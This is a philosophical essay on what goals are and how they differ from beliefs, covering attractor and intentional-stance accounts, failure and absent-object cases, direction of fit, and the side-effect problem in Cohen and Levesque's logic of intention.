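### Attractors and predictable patterns

Barandiaran and Rama are enactivists, who explain the mind through an organism's continuing interaction with its surroundings. They describe goals with the mathematics of changing systems, and don't locate a goal in any one place. In this mathematics, an *attractor* is a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as a ball on a hilly surface tends to settle in a valley.

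Barandiaran and Rama propose that goals are *transient* attractors, because goals stop attracting us once we have reached them. They see that a goal can't simply be an attractor, because otherwise whatever state an agent ended up in would be its goal, so it could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, where the ball's weight changes the slopes that guide it. When an agent reaches a goal, the landscape changes and other goals take over. Nothing in the agent has to encode the goal explicitly.

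One of their examples is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. He finds none in the fridge or the pantry, tries a shop, and gets some at a café. Then he goes back to look for the glass. Each goal is a means to a higher one. When a means fails, he tries another or, if none are left, turns to another goal. His highest goal is to maintain the whole network of habits that makes him who he is.

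Barandiaran and Rama use this structure to specify when behaviour is goal-directed. The goal must shape the behaviour from its start. A man who finds a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there to find it, but he does bend down to pick it up. The agent must also be able to compensate for disturbances, and how it stops must depend on whether it has succeeded. After a failure it might adjust its method, try something else or give up in frustration, whereas a broken washing machine repeats its programme forever.

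The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a less demanding view, on which to have a goal is to be reliably predictable when treated as an agent that wants certain things and acts sensibly to get them. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*, and distinguishes it from predicting what something will do from its physical make-up or from its design. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that, if Dennett is right, there is no sharp line between an animal that really has goals and one that behaves as if it had them.

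Gallagher (2024), in *Intentions and Representations*, reads Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" as saying that representations are real enough if scientists find them useful in explanations. Dennett does not mean that goals are fictions. An observer who assumes that a carpenter wants a nail flush can predict that she will keep hitting it, pull it up if it goes too deep, and borrow a hammer if hers breaks. Someone who tracked only her muscles would have to work out each movement separately and would miss what the movements have in common. Dennett can say that this common pattern is in her behaviour, whatever turns out to be in her head.

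### The cat and the missing mouse

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the cybernetic definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that Rosenblueth and colleagues never say what they mean by "correlation", and that their definition of behaviour covers a motionless object with other things moving around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year and complained that Taylor hadn't offered an account of his own. Taylor admitted this and proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something still in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about, though the agent need not be conscious of either.

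The two sides also disagreed about machines. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without implicitly relying on human purposes. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply that a weapon could be organised so that it killed innocent people, against its designer's intentions. The weapon's behaviour would then serve a different purpose from its designer's. This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't explain how to tell which of the weapon's many effects is its goal.

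Israel Scheffler sharpened the dispute in 1959, and again in a 1963 book. In his best-known example, a cat crouches at a mouse hole that has no mouse in it. The cat is still hunting a mouse, but it can't be receiving signals from one, and it won't reach any final condition in relation to one. Rosenblueth and colleagues might say that the signals come from the hole, or from an old smell, but the cat isn't trying to catch either of those.

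This problem is easy to overlook in the torpedo's case because the ship is there the whole time. The carpenter's case is more like the cat's, because the flush nail doesn't exist until she has finished and so can't affect her while she works. If goals are representations, neither case is mysterious, since a representation doesn't need its object to exist.

Field theory does better here than the 1943 definition because a field doesn't depend on the thing it leads to. Babcock and McShea note that a magnetic field exists even when there is no iron nearby. Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The salmon might still follow whatever it usually follows and arrive at a dry valley. Similarly, the smell of a mouse that left yesterday could keep a cat at the hole.

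The reply fails when the thing sought never existed, as when explorers looked for the fountain of youth, because there was nothing to leave a trace or give off a field. An agent can also keep a goal after losing the field that guided it. A beetle with a shield over its head gets no guidance from the sky, and it's natural to describe it as failing to get away from the pile rather than as having stopped trying. One can't be sure about a beetle, but a hiker who has lost every landmark in fog certainly still wants to get home.

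Barandiaran and Rama give two examples of their own in which the object of a goal is missing. A migrating bird still flies towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and a young musician dreams of performing in a famous concert hall that no longer exists. They reply that the attractor belongs to the whole system of agent and surroundings, rather than being the place itself, and that this system can keep its shape after the place has gone.

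This works well for the bird, whose route and habits formed when there was something to fly to, but the musician is harder to explain. Suppose she doesn't know the hall has been demolished and practises every day for her concert there. Then a friend tells her, and she gives up the plan. The hall was already gone while she was practising, so she gave up because her belief about it changed. That belief mattered because of what she wanted, and both the belief and the desire seem to be states of hers. Barandiaran and Rama could say that the friend's remark reshaped the landscape, but they would still need to explain why a remark about that hall did so when a remark about another hall wouldn't have.

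Dennett's account allows for goals whose objects are missing, because the intentional stance describes the cat in terms of wants and beliefs, which can be about things that don't exist. Anyone who treats the cat as wanting a mouse and believing that there is one in the hole will predict its behaviour well, whether or not a mouse is there.

### Failing to reach the goal

Some things never reach their goals. The machine that overshoots its light aims at the light but misses every time. If goals are patterns in what things actually do, it's hard to say how this machine differs from one with no goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories, because they identify a goal from the occasions when something achieved it.

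The natural reply is to define a thing's goal by what it *would* do. On this view, the cat has the goal of catching a mouse because it would catch the mouse if one came out. Tugby doubts that this approach can succeed, because it faces the same kinds of counterexample as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in certain conditions.

Suppose that, if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would immediately offer the cat salmon, which it prefers to mice. The cat would turn to the salmon and ignore the mouse. So the cat would not catch a mouse if one came out, even though it is waiting for one. Philosophers had already noticed this problem with electrical wires. A wire can be live even if it is attached to a device that cuts the power as soon as anything touches it.

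David Lewis proposed repairing the analysis of dispositions by supposing that the object keeps the relevant internal properties for long enough. For the cat, we would ask what it would do if it kept certain physical and psychological properties until the hunt was over. This deals with the salmon case, but it brings in the cat's psychology, which the definition was supposed to do without.

Defining an agent's goal by what it would do gives the wrong result for a bird of prey that always strikes slightly off target, wounding its prey without killing it. The bird will go on wounding prey if its internal properties stay the same, so by this definition its goal is to wound. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* makes a similar objection to Nagel's account. A faulty system can be persistent and plastic with respect to the wrong state, and the account then assigns it the wrong goal.

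Adding that the bird would kill its prey if no obstacle interfered doesn't fix the definition, because nobody can list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that prevents success, the definition requires only that the bird would succeed unless something stopped it, which is true of anything. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no better definition is possible, but the failed repairs are a good reason to try a different kind of account.

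Tugby prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real disposition, or *power*, which explains what a thing would do but isn't defined by it. A bird can be directed towards killing without ever managing it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The account therefore allows for goals that are never achieved. But it also makes being directed at an outcome a basic feature of the world, when the original aim was to explain it in terms of ordinary mechanisms. Tugby also admits that it is unclear whether his account can cover impossible goals. It would be odd to say that the geometers who tried to square the circle had a power to do it.

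Field theory partly accounts for goal-directed behaviour that fails. A turtle that drowns in a net was still in a field that would have led it home, but the net and the fishing boat were in that field too. Babcock and McShea say that a field is necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient, and that whether it steers a given thing depends on the mechanisms inside that thing. Telling a turtle that fails to get home from a piece of driftwood therefore requires looking inside the turtle.

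### What infants get wrong

Barandiaran and Rama give the most developed account of failure among these theorists, and they apply it to an experiment with infants. An adult hides a toy in place A, and an infant of eight to twelve months finds it there. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. If the infant then has to wait a few seconds, it usually reaches for A again. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error.

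On a simple representational account, the infant reaches to A because it wants the toy and wrongly believes it is there. Barandiaran and Rama attribute the error to a failure of coordination between parts of the behaviour rather than to a false belief. On their account, two attractors conflict, one being the arm's built-up habit of reaching to A and the other a short-term memory that pulls it towards B.

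The experiments they cite support them on this. Infants do better on the B trials if they search standing up instead of sitting down. They also make no robust errors in versions of the task that measure where they look. A false belief about the toy should affect looking and reaching alike, whatever the infant's posture. A defender of representations could say that the infant represents the toy's place correctly but that habit controls the arm, which is roughly how Castelfranchi treats automatic actions. That concedes a lot, because much of the explanation then doesn't involve the goal.

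Yet reaching for A is only a mistake if the infant was trying to get the toy, since an infant that was just repeating a movement would have succeeded. Barandiaran and Rama point to evidence that infants look more at the people around them right after a wrong search, as if something unexpected had happened. Some psychologists also told them that infants sometimes go directly from A to B after failing, but Barandiaran and Rama found almost nothing published on this. More evidence of that kind would help to show that the infant has a goal beyond the movement.

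Their own account requires the agent to be sensitive to the distance between its present state and its goal. They accept that behaviourists may describe this sensitivity as a disposition, cognitive scientists as a representation of a future state, and enactivists as something "virtual". So the idea of a transient attractor doesn't by itself rule out representations. It describes the pattern of goal-directed behaviour, and something in the infant may still have to represent the toy to produce that pattern.

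### A mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream

Even a successful hunt doesn't settle what the cat was after. Scheffler's cat would pounce on a mouse, but it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. Until something appears, the cat's behaviour looks the same whichever it wants. If its goals are whatever it would pursue, it is hunting mice, birds and cream at once.

The same problem affects the idea of a final condition. A torpedo that hits a ship also reaches the source of a noise, makes a hole in some steel and destroys itself. Each of these outcomes is a correlation with an object or event, so each could be the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues can narrow the list by asking which signals correct the torpedo's course. If it would follow a loudspeaker just as readily, its goal may have been to reach the source of the noise.

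Experiments can often distinguish between candidate goals. Okasha describes freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright pointed out that tests with artificial lamps can show that the plankton are tracking a constant level of light. The evolutionary benefit is probably something that correlates with the light level, such as avoiding predators. That benefit is an external function, and the plankton don't have to represent it.

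It's less clear that experiments settle the matter for the cat. If we released a mouse and a bird together, the one it chased would show which it prefers when it can see both, but not necessarily what it was waiting for a minute earlier. People don't face this uncertainty about themselves. A woman on a station platform knows whether she is waiting for a train or for a friend who is on it, without having to watch her own behaviour. Dennett would say that if two descriptions predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct. This is plausible for many cats, but much less so for the woman.

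Accounts based on behaviour also attribute goals to too many things. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom wherever it starts and however often someone pushes it, so its behaviour is both plastic and persistent. Nagel tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of each other. Bedau replies with a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, but this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. Requiring two independent forces that restore the system doesn't help either, because a steel pendulum with a magnet under it meets that requirement and still has no goal.

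Bedau concludes that such accounts fail because they leave out value, the idea that the goal is in some way good. Babcock and McShea accept that the marble is goal-directed and say that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Their view is consistent, but it makes the interesting differences between the marble and the carpenter harder to state. The carpenter differs in more than complexity, because she can aim at a state that nothing around her is pushing her towards, and she can change her aim while the board stays the same.

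The representational view doesn't completely escape this problem. If the cat has a representation of what it wants, something must make it a representation of a mouse and not of any small edible thing that moves, and behaviour doesn't settle that either. It is also difficult, as Tugby says, to see how very simple systems could literally have inner representations. But the view does allow researchers to look in the brain, where they might find a difference between two cats that behave alike, even if no mouse ever comes out.

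### A holiday in April

The examples so far have involved immediate goals. In *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, Schlosser thinks that distant goals are the real difficulty for explaining action without representations. His example is someone who decides to go on holiday in April to a place with beautiful beaches.

The decision and the holiday are months apart, so something has to connect them. Her present surroundings can't connect them, since she may be in an office in January with no beach in sight. Habit can't either, because she may never have taken such a holiday before. Calling a taxi and boarding a plane may be habits, but combining them for this purpose is new.

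Schlosser grants that a simple decision, such as deciding to invite a friend to dinner when they next meet, might just create a disposition to behave in a certain way. The holiday is different because in January the person hasn't chosen a country or a means of travel, so there is no particular action for her to be disposed to perform. Over the following weeks she chooses an island, then a flight, then a hotel. Whatever lasts from January to April must be able to have an abstract content, and to take on more specific goals as parts.

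Schlosser poses a dilemma for the view that goals are attractors. If an attractor belongs to the agent and her surroundings together, it isn't stable enough, because her surroundings keep changing. If it is a state of the agent alone, it must be either a disposition to behave, which can't explain her plan, or a state with abstract content and a structure of sub-goals. He thinks a state with that content and structure is a mental representation, even if it is called an attractor.

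The argument is an inference to the best explanation, as he admits, and it rules out only the alternatives proposed so far. Barandiaran and Rama try to supply the structure he asks for with their nested goals, and they might say that a person's whole network of habits is stable enough to carry a plan. But they would have to show how that network can contain the goal of going "somewhere with beaches" before it contains the goal of going to any particular beach.

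A critic might also point out that people keep plans outside their heads, in diaries and on tickets, which reduces how much they have to remember. But a diary entry that reads "beach, April" is still a representation, and it helps only someone who can read it and still wants to go. Such entries would count against the claim that every part of a goal is inside the agent, but not against the claim that goals are representations.

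Schlosser goes further and argues that skilled actions need representations too, because they usually serve plans. A pianist moving her fingers, for example, is carrying out an intention to play a certain tune. But the conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because a plan can start a skilled routine that contains no representations of its own. The A-not-B experiments also suggest that such routines can work against what the agent is trying to do.

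### Three ways in which biologists attribute goals

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions with the same word. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals.

The oldest context is the mid-twentieth-century debate about living processes that reach an endpoint despite disturbances. For example, a tadpole develops into a frog, the body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent, and salmon return to their home streams. Another context is the study of animal minds, where researchers ask whether an animal acts because it mentally represents what it wants. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing and lead predators away from their young, adjusting the display to the predator's position. Some researchers think that only a want can explain this. Others make a food less attractive to rats and test whether the rats still work for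 it.

Evolutionary biologists describe an organism as if it were pursuing its own survival and reproduction. They may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Nobody thinks the bee has this in mind. Okasha defends this way of speaking because an organism's traits usually work together towards one end. It can mislead when they don't. A parasite called the liver fluke makes infected ants climb blades of grass each evening and clamp themselves to the tips, where sheep are likely to eat them. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, so asking what the ant is trying to achieve would not explain its behaviour.

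An insect that flies towards a light counts as goal-directed in the debate about living processes, but in the study of animal minds it is a standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed. Babcock and McShea can therefore be right that a larger structure steers the insect without contradicting Castelfranchi, who would not count every such insect as having a goal.

Okasha isn't sure that all the cases in the oldest debate belong together. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help a biologist explain how a salmon finds its stream, and people may group the two only because both look like the work of something with an aim. If they share anything deeper, he thinks the best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about. But he doubts that every case involves such a state, since that would mean that something in a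 tadpole's genes represents a frog.

Animal behaviour can also be misleading. Portia, a hunting spider, takes long detours during which it loses sight of its prey, and it seems to study the route before it sets off. But Okasha reports that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. A follower of Dennett might have predicted the detours correctly by treating the spider as a planner. Only experiments on what the spider responds to revealed that it wasn't planning.

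Outside influences explain the most when something in the surroundings can guide each step. Fields explain embryonic cells, sunflowers by day and a beetle's straight path well, and feedback from a target explains homing torpedoes. Barandiaran and Rama are most convincing on skilled movements and on errors that depend on posture or habit. Dennett's stance suits evolutionary biology and any case where people need to predict what something will do but don't much care how it works.

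These accounts do less well with goals whose objects are absent, impossible or months away, unless they add a lasting state of the agent that is about the goal. Such goals are common among humans but may be rare among animals. The carpenter is an intermediate case. Light from the nail guides her every blow, and much of her skill may be in her arm, but neither determines how high she wants the nail's head to be.

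## The view that goals and beliefs differ only in use

Suppose a carpenter does have a mental representation of a flush nail as her goal. She also has beliefs about nails, boards and hammers. Her goal could be in the same code as those beliefs or in a code of its own. Castelfranchi thinks it needs no code of its own. *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* (Castelfranchi, 2016) describes beliefs and goals as "one and the same kind of representations, simply employed in two different ways".

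### One picture, two uses

His example is a visual image, which a person can use at one time as a belief about how things are and at another as a goal. The carpenter pictures an unbroken wooden surface while she hammers, and she might call up the same picture a week later when a customer asks how she left the board. Nothing in the picture shows whether she is using it as a goal or a belief. Similarly, an architect's drawing could be a survey of an existing house or a plan for one not yet built, and a builder couldn't tell which from the lines alone.

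The idea also appears throughout Castelfranchi's work on expectations. He analyses an expectation as a belief about the future combined with a goal. A carpenter who expects a customer to pay on Friday thinks payment is likely and wants it. If she wants the money but is less sure of getting it, she hopes for it. If Friday passes without a payment, she is disappointed. In each case, her beliefs and her goal are about the same event.

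The shared-format thesis allows both beliefs and goals to take the form of images as well as sentences. Someone walking to the office assumes the floor will hold, and Castelfranchi thinks this assumption can have a sensory-motor or procedural form.

Some kinds of goal depend on a particular format. A desire, in Castelfranchi's narrow sense, is always in a sensory-motor code, which is why imagining a meal can make a person's mouth water. An intention can be in any code. The restriction on desires is consistent with the thesis, because people also use sensory-motor images to remember what a meal tasted like. To refute the thesis, a critic would have to find a code in which an agent could want things but not record how things are, or the reverse.

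Castelfranchi defends the thesis by arguing that an agent can believe that her goal is satisfied only if the belief and the goal can match, so the two must be representations of the same kind. But representations of different kinds can also match, as when a police officer checks a photograph against a written description. The argument needs a reason to think that the mind doesn't match beliefs and goals in this way, or some other support.

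### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers reached a similar view in a different way. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists could be identical.

The two lists differ when something goes wrong. Suppose the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he has to correct it by changing what he bought rather than his list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he corrects it by changing the list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*.

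The example suits the shared-format thesis well, because the two lists can have the same words, on the same kind of paper, for the same groceries. If the shopper lost his list, he could even shop from the detective's record of last week's trip. It also doesn't matter who wrote the shopper's list. Anscombe pointed out that if his wife wrote it, it is an order rather than an expression of his own intention, but it has the same relation to what he buys.

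A person uses a list on paper, but if there are lists in the head, something else has to make one work as a shopping list and another as a record.

### Two boxes

Stephen Schiffer suggested a picture of how this might work, and Jerry Fodor made it popular in *Psychosemantics* (1987). On this picture, a person who believes that the nail is flush has a mental sentence with that meaning in her "belief box", while a person who wants it to be flush has a sentence with the same meaning in her "desire box".

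Each box stands for a set of causes and effects, not a place in the brain. Perception and inference put sentences into the belief box, where they serve as premises for further conclusions. A sentence in the desire box combines with beliefs to produce action. Fodor held that the sentences belong to an inner language of thought. Castelfranchi doesn't have to accept that, since the boxes could just as well hold pictures. He also keeps separate boxes for beliefs and desires, unlike philosophers who think wanting something is a way of believing it would be good.

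Many philosophers divide up speech in the same way. "The office door is shut" and "Shut the office door!" seem to share a content, which one speaker asserts and the other commands. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, doubts that they share anything that could be true or false, but grants it for the sake of argument and asks what each speaker can infer. Suppose that if the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away. Someone who asserts that the door is shut can conclude that Smith is away, but someone who orders a colleague to shut it can't conclude anything about Smith from the order, because the door may still be open.

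The same goes for believing that the door is shut and wanting it shut. So even if the two boxes contain identical sentences, the same rules of inference can't apply to both. Archer proposes that direction of fit consists in this difference. On this view, an attitude has belief's direction of fit if it can serve as an assertion in reasoning, and desire's if it can serve only as a command.

### When the world disagrees

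Michael Smith offered a more causal account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He suggested that a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring *p* about. If the carpenter thinks that the nail is flush and then sees its head 5 mm above the board, she stops believing that it is flush. If she wanted it flush, she still does, and picks up the hammer.

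This account is attractive because it explains the difference between beliefs and goals without referring to what ought to happen, could apply to a dog as easily as to a carpenter, and could in principle be tested by experiment. It also doesn't specify a format for either state, so the two could be in the same code.

But the tendencies aren't reliable. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, gives the example of wanting a car to be red now. Someone who sees that it isn't red will probably give up this desire, because nobody can change a car's colour at this moment. (She may start wanting it to be red soon, but that is another desire.) Beliefs can also persist despite contrary evidence. A person who has trusted a friend for years may go on believing he is innocent when everything seems to point to his guilt.

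In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) also use fickle desires and stubborn beliefs to argue against this approach. Their opponents are followers of David Hume, who have used direction of fit to explain his remark that a desire has no "representative quality". This use is slightly odd, because if a desire represents nothing, there is nothing for the world to fit. Direction of fit goes more naturally with Castelfranchi's view that goals are representations than with what Hume wrote.

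*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) describes another objection, that the "perception that not-*p*" looks and works like a belief. If it is a belief, Smith has explained belief in terms of belief. If it is only an appearance, the account gives the wrong result for familiar illusions. Someone who has just measured two lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways goes on believing that they are equal, even though they still look unequal.

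A defender of Smith can answer both objections, at least in part. Tendencies have exceptions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and perhaps something similarly keeps a belief in a friend's innocence from showing its usual tendency. As for the circularity, functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, usually define several together, so none has to be defined before the others. For example, perceptions tend to cause beliefs, beliefs tend to drive out contrary beliefs, and beliefs and desires together cause actions.

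The second answer seems right, but it changes the account. Belief and desire now differ in their place in a whole network, and their reaction to a mismatch is only one part of that. *In a Fitter Direction* (Milliken, 2008) argues on similar grounds that philosophers should abandon the metaphor, because it hides how complicated the roles of belief and desire are. Someone who thinks that goals and beliefs differ in use can agree, because "use" is imprecise enough to cover a complicated role as well as a simple one.

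### What ought to change

Mark Platts described direction of fit in terms of what *should* happen. A person should discard a false belief, but has no reason to discard a desire just because it is unfulfilled. Instead, "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit" the desire. This account easily handles the stubborn friend, who ought to change her mind even if she has no tendency to do so. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) raises objections to Smith and also favours a normative account.

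Platts's claim that the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires is hard to make precise. Frost objects that if somebody wants to commit a murder out of mere curiosity, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit that desire. Platts could mean only that the world falls short *by the standard of* the desire. That is true of the would-be murderer, but it only means that he hasn't got what he wants.

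The "should" for beliefs isn't simple either. David Velleman observed that people who assume something, or fantasise about it, treat it as true, just as believers do. But they needn't stop if it is false. A carpenter who knows that a board is pine can still assume it is oak to work out how long it would then take to dry. Archer concludes that a rule for revising beliefs reflects their aim, which is truth, and that assumptions have the same direction of fit without that aim. This complication suits the shared-format thesis, because the same content can be the object of a belief, an assumption, a daydream, a fear and a goal, and so has many more than two uses.

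Lloyd Humberstone tried to say where the norms come from. He proposed that each attitude comes with an intention about that attitude, which he wrote roughly as follows:

Belief: Intend(not believing *p*, given that not-*p*)

Wanting: Intend(*p*, given that one wants *p*)

On Humberstone's account, a believer intends not to believe what is false, and a person who wants something intends that it come about. Frost objects that people can be alienated from what they want. A man trying to give up smoking may badly want a cigarette and have no intention of getting one. Humberstone recognised the difficulty and said that "intention" was too strong a word, but he had no better one to offer.

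Frost's other objection, which is more serious here, is that intention itself belongs with wanting rather than believing, so Humberstone's explanation of the difference assumes that we already understand the wanting side. Castelfranchi couldn't use the proposal, because he builds intentions out of goals and beliefs. The proposal also requires a dog to have intentions about its own beliefs before it can believe that there is food in the bowl, which seems too demanding.

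### What a representation is for

A third way to explain use is by biological function, which fits best with a definition of goals as representations whose function is to govern behaviour. Ruth Millikan holds that a representation's function depends on how the mechanisms that produce and use it helped the organism's ancestors to survive. A descriptive representation fulfils its function by corresponding to how things are, and a directive one by getting the organism to bring about what it represents.

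This account has an advantage over Smith's because something can have a function without performing it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a stubborn belief can have the function of recording how things are even though it does so badly, and a fickle desire can have the function of guiding action even if it vanishes before anyone acts. The account also does not imply that the world ought to satisfy the curious murderer, since it uses "ought" only in the sense of "this heart ought to be beating".

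Millikan argues that a goal such as wanting nails to be flush can have a function even if it never helped anyone's ancestors survive. Natural selection favoured mechanisms that form goals and act on them, and these mechanisms give a function to each goal they produce, including goals that no earlier creature had. Similarly, a photocopier's purpose is to copy whatever document someone puts in it, even one that didn't exist when the machine was built.

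In a 1995 essay, Millikan also argued that the simplest representations describe and direct at once. She called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. In her view, only more sophisticated animals have some representations that only describe and others that only direct, which they must combine to act.

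Nicholas Shea develops a related distinction in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Very roughly, an inner state has descriptive content if it helps the system succeed by corresponding to a condition that already holds, and directive content if it helps by producing a condition. Shea's account applies to simple mechanisms in the brain, below the level of a person's beliefs and desires.

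The honeybee dance gives some support to the shared-format thesis, since a single dance both describes and instructs, and can hardly do so in two different codes. But the support is limited, because the description and the instruction differ in content. The dance describes the nectar as being, say, 500 metres away in the direction of the sun, and it directs the bees to fly 500 metres in that direction. The carpenter's picture was supposed to keep the same content when she went from wanting the nail to be flush to believing that it was.

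### Are the two directions mirror images?

Frost's main objection, made in a chapter that later became a 2014 article, is that all these accounts treat belief and desire as opposite versions of a single relation. Frost thinks that no such relation exists, and that the symmetry of the slogans about mind and world has misled philosophers.

A false belief is an error in a way that an unfulfilled desire is not. If Anna believes that it is raining and it isn't, she has made a mistake. If she wants it to rain and it doesn't, she may be disappointed, but she hasn't made a mistake.

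Frost also thinks that philosophers have misread Anscombe. In her story, the shopper's mistake is in his performance, not in the world or his state of mind, because he picked up margarine when he meant to buy butter. So she was comparing a state, the detective's record, with an event, the shopper's buying something. On Frost's reading, beliefs are judged by whether they are true and actions by whether they succeed, so there is no need for a mental state that is the mirror image of belief.

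Beliefs and intentions may also differ in what they are about. People believe *that* something is the case, but they intend *to do* something. Castelfranchi agrees that an intention is always an intention to do something. If a man says he intends that John should go to Naples, Castelfranchi takes him to mean that he intends to bring it about that John goes. But only the intended action has the form "to do", and its aim, that John is in Naples, is something a person could equally well believe.

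Frost makes a strong case against treating goals and beliefs as mirror images, but the shared-format thesis can be true even if Frost is right. The same hammer can drive in a nail or hold a door open, though these uses are neither opposites nor two versions of a single relation. If Frost is right, someone who says that goals and beliefs differ only in use can't explain the difference by citing two directions of fit. They have to describe how the mind uses each, and the descriptions may have little in common.

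### Reasons to think that the format is shared

The best arguments for the thesis come from activities that use beliefs and goals together, and planning is the clearest case. Suppose that Anna wants the noise in her office to stop. She believes that if the door is shut, the noise will stop, so she forms the goal of shutting the door. This works without translation only if "the noise stops" is the same in her goal as in her belief, and if "the door is shut" can move from that belief into a new goal. If goals had a code of their own, she would need one translation to find the relevant belief and another to turn part of it into a goal.

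An agent also has to combine goals with beliefs to spot conflicts between its goals. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), consider an agent who wants *p* and wants *q*, and believes that *p* rules out *q*. The formulas *p* and *q* are consistent with each other, so the agent can discover the conflict only by drawing an inference from both goals and the belief. For example, someone who wants to spend Christmas in Rome and with her mother sees no conflict until she learns that her mother will be in Leeds.

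When an agent stops pursuing a goal also depends on the goal's content. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's model, the belief that leads an agent to drop a goal as achieved has the same content as the goal. The carpenter puts down her hammer when she believes that the nail is flush. Castelfranchi goes further and writes that achieving a goal "just means to *believe* that the goal is achieved". This can't be quite right, because a carpenter with poor eyesight may believe that the nail is flush and stop while its head is still 1 mm above the wood, without having achieved her goal.

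People react to beliefs that match or contradict their goals even when there is no action to take. Castelfranchi mentions the sadness of learning that one's mother has died and the pleasure of an unexpected kiss from her. Fear also combines a belief with a goal. Someone who fears that the roof will leak thinks that it might and wants it not to. If she had to represent the leak in one code for beliefs and another for goals, it would be a little surprising that the belief and the goal combine so easily into one emotion.

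This shows that beliefs and goals can share *contents*, but not that they share a format, because a good enough translator could preserve the content while changing the code. Part of the argument for a shared format is economy. People can want something as soon as they can think about it. A child who has just learned what a giraffe is can immediately believe that there is one in the garden, want one for her birthday, or be afraid of meeting one. If beliefs and goals used separate codes, she would have to learn about giraffes twice, or have a translator that could handle every new idea as soon as she got it.

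That is a good reason to believe that conceptual goals, the sort that people express in words, draw on the same resources as beliefs. It gives us little reason to believe the same about the goal of a finger movement, because a giraffe-style argument needs related beliefs, and people don't usually form beliefs about how far each finger will bend.

### One language, two operators

Logicians who study rational agents use a notation in which beliefs and goals can have the same contents. They add two operators to a single language. If *p* is any formula in the language, such as "the tooth is filled", BEL(*p*) means that the agent believes it and GOAL(*p*) means that it is one of her goals. Because both operators apply to every formula, the agent can want anything she can believe. Programmers do something similar when they give a software agent separate stores for its beliefs and its goals.

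These logics are not evidence about the format of beliefs and goals. A formula specifies what an agent believes or wants in the logician's notation, but not how the agent represents it. Similarly, a biographer can report a composer's beliefs and wishes in English even if the composer thought mostly in tunes. The logics are more useful for working out the consequences of assuming that beliefs and goals have the same contents, and they soon ran into a difficulty.

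Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) describes a woman with toothache who decides to have her tooth filled. She has never heard of anaesthetics, so she believes the filling will hurt. She is willing to put up with the pain, but would certainly deny that she is going to the dentist in order to be in pain.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a *world* is a complete course of events. BEL(*p*) is true if *p* holds in every world that is compatible with the woman's beliefs. GOAL(*p*) is true if *p* holds in every world that she has chosen, which means roughly every world in which things go as she has decided. Since she is realistic, she chooses only from worlds that she believes to be possible. The difficulty follows in four steps:

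1. She has the goal of having her tooth filled, so it is filled in every world that she has chosen.
2. She believes that if it is filled, it will hurt, so this conditional holds in every world that she believes to be possible.
3. Her chosen worlds are all among the worlds that she believes to be possible, so the conditional holds in them too.
4. Therefore it hurts in every world that she has chosen, and GOAL(pain) is true.

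Logicians call this the *side-effect problem*. By similar reasoning, anything else the woman thinks is bound to happen would be one of her goals, including tomorrow's sunrise.

Cohen and Levesque accepted these results for GOAL, which in their logic covers everything that comes with the agent's choice. To capture her real aims, they used a narrower notion, the *persistent goal*. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal if she believes that *p* is not yet true, has chosen that it will be, and won't give this up until she believes either that *p* has come about or that it never will. The pain is not a persistent goal, because if the dentist offers an anaesthetic, the woman stops believing that the filling has to hurt and can drop the pain from her plans without having suffered it.

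This is ingenious, but it makes her aims depend on whether her belief could change. Suppose nothing would ever convince her that fillings can be painless. Then the pain stays in her chosen worlds for as long as the filling does, so it becomes a persistent goal after all. But holding a fixed belief about fillings shouldn't make pain one of her aims.

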